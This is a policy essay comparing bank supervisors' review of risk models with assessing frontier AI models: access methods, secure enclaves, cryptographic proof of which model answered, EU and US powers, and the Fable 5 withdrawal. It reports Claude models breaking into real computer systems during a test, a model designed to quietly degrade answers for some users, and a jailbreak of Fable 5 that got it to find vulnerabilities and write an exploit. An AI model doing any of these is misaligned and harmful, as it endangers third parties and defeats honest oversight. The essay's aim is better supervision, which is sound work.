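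In May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent deceptive messages to staff and used AI agents to look for weaknesses. At about the same time, METR accidentally left one of its databases open to queries through its public transcript viewer. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but it held some output from sensitive models. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had probed the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read any private data.

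METR limits what each person can see. This worked in March, because the researcher had no sensitive access and the stolen key therefore gave access only to public models. It failed in May, when sensitive data reached a database meant for ordinary data, though luckily the attackers missed it. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and set up alerts for unusual use of keys. These steps are sensible, but a group of METR's size will struggle to keep out determined attackers. The incidents are a good reason to leave weights and the most sensitive records with the developer, but not to refuse access altogether, since no weights leaked and the OCC kept its right to examine banks after losing more sensitive material than METR did.

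An assessor's mistakes can also harm people outside the assessment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for a test, broke into real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because a third party's evaluation environment was misconfigured. Before a developer switches off safeguards for an assessor, it can reasonably ask for proof that the test environment is isolated from outside systems.

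### Running tools through an interface

Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, runs the tools that an assessor requests and returns the results.

Some information can still leak. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and details of its architecture, such as the width of its internal layers. This might interest a competitor, but it is far less valuable than the weights. The developer can round the numbers or limit how many the assessor receives, though either step makes the tests somewhat less precise.

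The assessor still has to trust the developer to load the right model and return complete results. An assessor who can use a made-up fact to confirm that fine-tuning took place can also use it to test other tools, because a copy trained on the fact should show different activations when it comes up. This would show the tool is running on that copy, but not that the copy came from the model customers use.

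An interface adds little computation, because the tools would need about the same amount wherever they ran. Its larger drawback is inflexibility, since it offers only the tools that somebody thought of in advance, and an assessor who finds something odd may need a new one the same day. The developer could let assessors run their own code in a sealed environment, but its staff would then have to check that the code doesn't copy the weights.

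### Secure enclaves

An interface also lets the developer see the assessor's questions, which is a problem if the supervisor wants to keep its tests secret. A secure enclave is hardware designed to hide data from everyone, including the computer's owner. The developer loads encrypted weights, the assessor loads encrypted tests, and the chip decrypts both only inside its protected area. The chip runs a program that both sides have approved and releases only the agreed results. It issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program and model it loaded.

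*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, explains that both sides must still trust the company that designed and made the chip, and the way that company manages its encryption keys. Enclaves also give only limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine. In an AI assessment, that attacker might be the developer, if the machine is in its own data centre. A tamper-evident case, or a site that neither side controls, would help.

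Model size is a more immediate obstacle. Current enclaves are typically unsuitable for the largest frontier models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties must be online at the same time. For now, enclaves are better suited to smaller models, or to searching a confidential set of documents.

Another weakness of an enclave that releases only a score is that an examiner often needs the transcripts to interpret it. Releasing the transcripts to the assessor alone keeps the test secret from the developer, but the developer has to accept that the assessor can see everything its model wrote.

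### Proving which model answered

A developer could let an assessor test one model and then serve customers another. An assessor with a copy of the weights can check whether the two models are the same, but most assessors will never have a copy. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) addresses the problem with a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular response.

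The proof is a zkSNARK, a short proof that someone carried out a calculation correctly, which reveals nothing about the secret numbers in it. Here the secret numbers are the weights. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, which it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, could support the identity claim as follows:

1. Before testing begins, the developer publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fits only one exact set of weights.
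2. The assessor tests the model, and the developer supplies proofs that the replies came from the weights behind that fingerprint.
3. After release, the supervisor collects replies through an ordinary customer account and asks for proofs against the same fingerprint.
4. If the developer has swapped the model, it can't produce valid proofs for those replies.

Anthropic tested the method on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the costs.

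| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Making the commitment | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | One H100 chip handles about 110 tokens a second, using 72 to 94 times the chip time of running the model normally |
| Storing a proof | About 19 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |

These proofs have quickly become much faster. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, notes that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, while FlashProve needs about nine seconds at its usual speed. As recently as February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best such proofs as thousands of times slower than running a model.

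A slowdown of 72 times is still far too much for proving every reply, but a supervisor doesn't need them all proved. One chip could prove all 3,000 conversations in the earlier medical-advice example, at 1,024 tokens each, in less than eight hours. The proofs would fill about 56 gigabytes, and a 24-core computer could check them in under an hour. These figures are for Maverick, and a model with more active weights would take longer.

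FlashProve can also produce its proofs after the model has replied, so a supervisor could pick replies to check at random once the developer can no longer change them. If a developer used a weaker model for 1 per cent of replies, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7 per cent to the chip time needed to run the service.

The prototype limits requests to 1,024 tokens, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). That is enough for a short conversation but not for a long chain of thought or an agent's attack on a practice network, which are the cases where a capability ceiling is most in doubt.

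The software also might not do what its designers intended. Claude helped to build it, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote machine-checked proofs of the main security guarantees. Pogorelec points out that the paper, the formal version and the running code may not match exactly, and that the program that produces the proofs has not been formally checked. If the checking program is sound, a mistake in the proof-producing program couldn't make a false proof pass, but it might leak information about the weights. Developers therefore have more reason than supervisors to inspect that program. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress".

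Methods that need less computation require more trust or more access. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compresses a model's activations into a small fingerprint that changes if the provider alters the model. To compare fingerprints, the checker has to rerun the model, which requires the weights or a trusted party who has them. Rerunning a prompt and comparing the answers requires the same access, and the answers can differ slightly even if the provider is honest. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes proofs that take milliseconds instead of minutes.

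Even a perfect proof would verify only part of the identity claim, because the commitment covers the weights but not the classifiers, system prompt or other software around them. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* gives the example of Claude Fable. According to its June 2026 system card, the system would degrade its behaviour without telling the user if a classifier detected someone using the model to develop frontier AI. A developer could do this by substituting a weaker model, which a proof would expose, or by changing the instructions given to the same weights, which the commitment doesn't cover. A supervisor would therefore also need a record of the settings in use, including any rule that treats some users differently.

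## Rejecting a model and the legal power to demand access

Bank supervisors rarely ban a risk model, even when they find a serious fault in it. They have milder measures, and a bank that can no longer use its model can still calculate its capital with a standard formula. AI supervisors have no agreed substitute for a rejected model, and in the United States they still mostly need a developer's consent to examine one.

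### Degrees of rejection

| Measure | Example from banking | Possible equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Order to fix | An ECB obligation with a deadline | Monitor every training run from a set date |
| Limit on use | An ECB limitation | Offer the model only with its cyber safeguards on, or only to vetted customers |
| Penalty | A higher capital multiplier, or an objection to a bank's capital plan | Stricter filters, or no new release until the fault is fixed |
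| Withdrawal of permission | A trading desk loses approval for its model | Take the model off the market |
| Removal of a whole class | The end of internal models for operational risk | Give no credit for any developer's own estimate of a certain risk |

Ordering a bank to fix a model is not enough by itself, because repairs can take more than a year and the bank may continue to hold too little capital in the meantime. When a fault makes the capital requirement too low, the ECB therefore acts immediately, for example by forbidding the bank to use the model for certain loans. The restriction usually applies until the ECB confirms in writing that the bank has met the linked obligation, so the bank gains nothing by delaying the repair.

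The ECB's orders depend on how precise the rules are. Where banks may design their own approach, it often told them to document, analyse or justify their choices better. It was more likely to make a bank change a calculation that the rules prescribe, such as the default rate. Few rules prescribe how to test a frontier model, so at first an AI supervisor would probably mostly order developers to justify their choices better.

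A penalty can apply before anyone has found the fault in a model. For example, a bank in the red backtesting zone must hold a third more capital than it would with the same model in the green zone.

The Basel Committee's current standard also lets supervisors withdraw permission from one trading desk without affecting the rest of the bank. A desk's model estimates the daily losses that should be exceeded on only one day in 100 and one day in 40. The desk must stop using the model if, within a year, its losses exceed the first estimate more than 12 times or the second more than 30 times. With an accurate model, losses would exceed them an average of 2.5 and about 6 times. The test is lenient, because a desk whose losses exceeded the first estimate at three times the expected rate would have only about a 4 per cent chance of failing on that count. An AI supervisor could similarly withdraw permission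 for one use of a model, such as security testing, without affecting its other uses.

The Federal Reserve could once object to a bank's capital plan after the yearly stress test, which stopped the bank from raising its dividend or buying back shares as planned. In 2014 it objected to Citigroup's plan, even though projected capital stayed above the minimum, because it doubted the bank's ability to project losses across its worldwide business. The Federal Reserve has since replaced these objections with the stress capital buffer. The older measure may suit AI better, because a supervisor could delay a developer's next release over poor record-keeping without disrupting customers of the current model.

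The broadest measure is to end the use of internal models for a whole category of risk, which supervisors can do even if no bank has failed an examination. In 2017 the Basel Committee decided to do this for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, lawsuits, failed computer systems and similar events. A few enormous losses matter most in this category, and banks had modelled them so differently that nobody could usefully compare the results.

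Banks now apply a formula to a measure of their income called the business indicator. The capital requirement is 12 per cent of the first €1 billion, 15 per cent of the next €29 billion and 18 per cent of the rest. A bank with an indicator of €2 billion therefore needs €270 million of capital, before any adjustment for its past losses. The formula is crude, but the bank can't lower the result by changing its assumptions.

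This is the closest banking precedent for AI risks that are catastrophic and very rare. A supervisor could refuse to relax its requirements based on any developer's own estimate of such a risk, such as the chance that its model helps to cause a pandemic. Developers could still make these estimates and release models, but they would need the same safeguards whatever their estimates.

### The standard formula and the output floor

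For home loans, the standard formula depends mainly on the size of the loan relative to the property's value. If the loan is between 60 and 80 per cent of that value, the Basel standard generally sets risk-weighted assets at 30 per cent of the loan. For the earlier example of €1 billion in home loans, this gives the following results.

| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8 per cent |
|---|---|---|
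| Standard formula | €300 million | €24.0 million |
| Bank's model, default probability of 1% | €251 million | €20.1 million |
| Bank's model, default probability of 0.5% | €156 million | €12.5 million |
| Output floor, 72.5% of the standard formula | €218 million | €17.4 million |

If the supervisor rejects the bank's model, the bank needs €3.9 million more capital than an honest model would require. That is expensive enough to make the bank care about approval, but the bank can keep lending. If the supervisor's only sanction were to close the mortgage business, it would probably hesitate to use it.

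The output floor limits how much a bank can gain even from an approved model. Under the Basel Committee's rules, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard formulas give. The EU began at 50 per cent in 2025 and is due to reach the full level in 2030. If these home loans were the bank's whole business, the full floor would not change the capital required under the honest model. But a bank that halved its estimate by leaving out a recession would need €17.4 million of capital instead of €12.5 million, even if no examiner noticed the omission.

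The floor doesn't fully correct the error, since the bank still holds €2.7 million too little. It can also discourage careful lending. The formula gives two loans the same weight if they are the same share of the property's value, even if one borrower has a much less secure job. A bank bound by the floor therefore saves no capital by lending to the safer borrower, who probably pays less interest.

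### What a developer could fall back on

A supervisor that rejects an AI model could send customers back to the last version it had accepted, either for everything or only for the subject in which the new model failed. Anthropic already does something similar for individual requests. When a cyber classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to the older Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

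This fallback would be ready in advance and would keep the business open, like the standard formula, but it isn't deliberately cautious. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software vulnerabilities that had led the government to act against Fable 5. Returning to the older model would therefore have kept the danger at a level the public already faced. The supervisor would also have to re-examine the older model from time to time, because attackers find better ways to use it.

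A new developer has no earlier model to return to. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the supervisor would have to reject an open-weight model before its release.

Falling back on the predecessor is also a poor way to address the risks of using a model inside the company, because the developer would still have the new model and its staff might let it write code or run experiments. A supervisor worried about sabotage could require staff to use the older model for sensitive work, such as maintaining the monitoring system, but would need access to internal logs to check whether they did.

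An AI version of the output floor would be a minimum set of safeguards required regardless of test results. For example, any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power might need biology classifiers, even if its developer was confident it couldn't help anyone make a weapon. This would limit the damage from poor elicitation, just as the bank's floor limits the damage from the missing recession. It would also impose unnecessary safeguards on some harmless models, and the supervisor would still have to test whether the classifiers worked.

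### Who has to supply the evidence

A bank that wants to hold less capital has to show that its model justifies the reduction. So when the ECB imposed limitations on models built from too little data, it didn't have to prove that the banks' estimates were wrong.

The same rule would reduce how much an AI supervisor needs to search. Suppose a developer claims to have monitored all 40 of its major training runs but can produce monitoring logs for only 34. If the supervisor has to prove that the developer failed to monitor some runs, it must search the company's servers and messages for the other six logs and question staff about them. If the burden of proof is on the developer instead, the claim fails once it cannot produce the logs, and the supervisor needs only the list of runs and whatever evidence the developer chooses to show.

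Economists have a standard argument for why firms would then disclose more. Suppose four developers have monitored 95, 80, 60 and 30 per cent of their runs. The supervisor knows these figures but not which developer each belongs to, and assumes that any developer withholding its records has monitored the average share for the group withholding them. If all four withhold their records, the supervisor assumes 66 per cent for each, so the best two do better by producing theirs. The average for the other two is then 45 per cent, so the developer at 60 per cent also produces its records. Only the developer at 30 per cent still withholds its records, and the supervisor can infer that it monitored the smallest share.

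This reasoning works only if the supervisor knows which records should exist and can check them. If a missing log counts against a developer, the developer has a reason to forge one or to leave the run off the list. The supervisor therefore needs less power to search for missing files, but it still needs access to computing bills, original logs and staff to check what it receives.

European AI law already applies the rule in one small way. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission tell a developer to identify and justify each trade secret in the documents it supplies. If the developer does not, the Commission may treat the information as containing no trade secrets.

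The main objection is that such a rule favours caution and can be very expensive. Nobody can prove that a model has no hidden aim or that no jailbreak will ever work, so a supervisor who demanded proof would reject every model. Anthropic made this argument about jailbreaks in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (June 2026). It suspected that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to them, and warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic benefits from a lenient standard, but it is right that a supervisor cannot use an impossible one to tell which models are worse.

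A simple calculation shows when caution is worth the cost. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, H the harm if a dangerous model is released, and C the cost of holding the model back. On average, holding it back is better if:

p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H

If holding the model back would cost $1 billion and a dangerous release would cost $2 billion, the supervisor should block the model only if it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If a dangerous release would cost $100 billion, the supervisor should block the model if the chance of danger is above 1 per cent. In the second case it makes sense for the developer to supply the evidence, because the supervisor should act on a small doubt.

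A good fallback lowers C. If customers can use the previous model and lose only $100 million, the threshold in the second case falls to 0.1 per cent. Supervisors can therefore reasonably demand more proof from a developer whose customers have a good alternative. All these figures are invented, and H is especially hard to estimate. C is also easy to underestimate, because it includes the lost work of people who would have used the new model to find and repair security flaws.

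### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission legal powers over general-purpose models that no private assessor has. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026, and its AI Office carries out much of the enforcement.

The Commission would normally start with documents. Under Article 91 of the AI Act (2024), it can request the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power as the basis for all the others, because the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable information about what a model can do and how the developer trained it.

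If the documents are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model through an API or other means, including access to source code. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. It doesn't first have to show that the developer has broken a rule.

Under the implementing regulation, in force since 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission can ask for a model's weights, the servers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can ask for every level of access that employees have, and more. It can also set a minimum speed for the service, which would prevent a developer from limiting a test to a few queries an hour.

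The Commission can require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the Commission's evaluators do. This helps keep test questions secret when the tests run on the developer's own computers. But those logs might also show whether an evaluator had copied something sensitive, so without them the developer depends more on the evaluator's security.

Anything the Commission requests must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so a question about safeguards wouldn't automatically justify a copy of the weights. The list doesn't name fine-tuning, though an evaluator with the weights could do it. ECB inspectors have the right to question staff of any rank, but Articles 91 and 92 don't expressly give the Commission that right. This makes a claim about monitoring harder to check, because staff may know about a run that nobody wrote down.

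The Commission can appoint outside experts, but must consider any ties they have to developers. These include shared staff or resources, and contracts with any developer during at least the previous 12 months. An organisation that had just spent six weeks inside OpenAI would not be automatically excluded. The developer can object to an expert's appointment, and the Commission can end the appointment if the expert's independence or security comes into serious doubt.

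After an evaluation, the Commission can use Article 93 to request compliance, make the developer reduce a risk if there is "serious and substantiated concern", or have it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, so a developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access.

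In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence shows, at first sight, that the developer has broken the Act. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. Lawyers and technical experts from outside the developer can usually see the unredacted file under confidentiality terms.

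The main difference from European banking is that an AI developer can launch a model without the supervisor's approval. The Commission has broad rights of access, but it therefore usually has to find a reason to intervene.

### The voluntary framework in the United States

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* on 2 June 2026. It told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval before release.

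The longest period in the American framework is thirty days, or about 21 working days. Charnock and colleagues regard 20 working days as the minimum even for their lowest level of access. The framework also selects models only by their cyber abilities, so it might never select a model that was dangerous in biology or inclined to sabotage but poor at hacking.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that gaps will remain if large developers decline to take part or the review is too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would give attackers a reason to target those systems. Banks made the same objection to their regulators.

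The government finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and that the text rules out restrictions on open models after their release. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued to obtain information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it.

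Keeping the cyber test's questions secret is reasonable, but it doesn't justify hiding which models qualify, what access officials get or how a developer can appeal. Banks got the Federal Reserve to publish its stress-test models by complaining about similar secrecy.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the president signed the order, the government used a separate directive to stop the release of two models. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the government directed it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

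A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law allows the department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip exporters, but never one this broad.

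The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models that it tested on writing the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do so.

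This comparison is the right test of whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. If weaker public models can do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 does little to stop it. The comparison doesn't show what else the jailbreak might have made possible. Anthropic chose and ran the tests, and the government has not published any evidence of its own, so outsiders have heard mainly one side.

The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. General access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely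 strong.

The episode shows that a government can reject a model within hours and that an outsider's queries can be enough to start the process. But the procedure was much worse than a bank would expect. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials described the evidence only orally. The ECB would have put both in writing and given a bank time to reply. In an emergency, the developer could reply after the rejection, but it would still need to know what to fix.

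Other developers noticed. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. In early July it received approval for a general launch, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress. The paper argues that a framework isn't really voluntary if the government can punish firms that don't cooperate. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, likewise concludes that the executive order made approval compulsory in practice.

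Both objectors accept some government control. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. It worries that a president could use secret rules to favour friends, for example by giving one party's campaign early access to a model. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the order had more to do with the administration's long dispute with Anthropic than with the model, but outsiders cannot settle this while the reasons remain secret.

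### Three proposals in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to give the government clearer powers, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

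| Proposal | Access | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Evaluations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluations, with government staff inside AI companies | The government can block a dangerous model and require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

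The MONITOR Act is closest to the way supervisors approve a bank's internal model. The developer can't release its model without approval, so delay costs it money and gives it a strong reason to produce good evidence quickly. The regulator would need enough staff to decide quickly, or safe models would be delayed.

The SAFE AI Act would help most with checking claims about training and internal use, because its evaluators would already be on site when something happened. They could see a model before anyone applied to release it, and unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, they would have a legal right to be there. The draft would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, giving them a financial reason to look for problems themselves. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is longer than many models stay at the frontier.

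The FRONTIER Act sets no binding standards, which could make its power to block models harder to use. A regulator that calls a model dangerous needs a standard to judge it against, and a developer will ask why its model failed when a rival's passed. The regulator could still act on strong evidence from a particular model, such as a successful attack on a hardened network.

### New limits on American bank examiners

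In 2026, while Congress considered new powers over AI developers, two American bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, made it harder for their examiners to criticise banks. They wanted examiners to concentrate on material financial risks instead of processes and documentation. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the new standards cover supervisory warnings and enforcement actions.

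There is a good case for the change. Examiners and banks have limited time, and a long list of minor faults can distract both from a serious one. The ECB's review of internal models, for example, left banks with some 4,000 lower-severity findings. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Despite those warnings, the bank had not dealt with its losses on long-term bonds in time.

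The same failure also supports the opposite conclusion, that examiners had seen many of the weaknesses and should have forced the bank to act sooner. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked the regulators to scrap the limits, warning that they could obstruct the oversight that growing AI risks require, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Poor processes can also quickly become expensive, as at JPMorgan, where spreadsheets filled in by hand might have looked like a documentation problem until the portfolio lost billions.

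AI supervisors could copy the ranking of findings by severity, so that a misspelt log entry doesn't receive the same attention as a missing one. Copying the restriction on criticising processes would be much more harmful. Bank examiners who overlook a poor process can still look at a bank's capital, loans and losses, but many AI risks have no similar record. If AI examiners could object only when serious harm was likely, they might be unable to object to missing training logs, even when they needed those logs to judge how likely the harm was.
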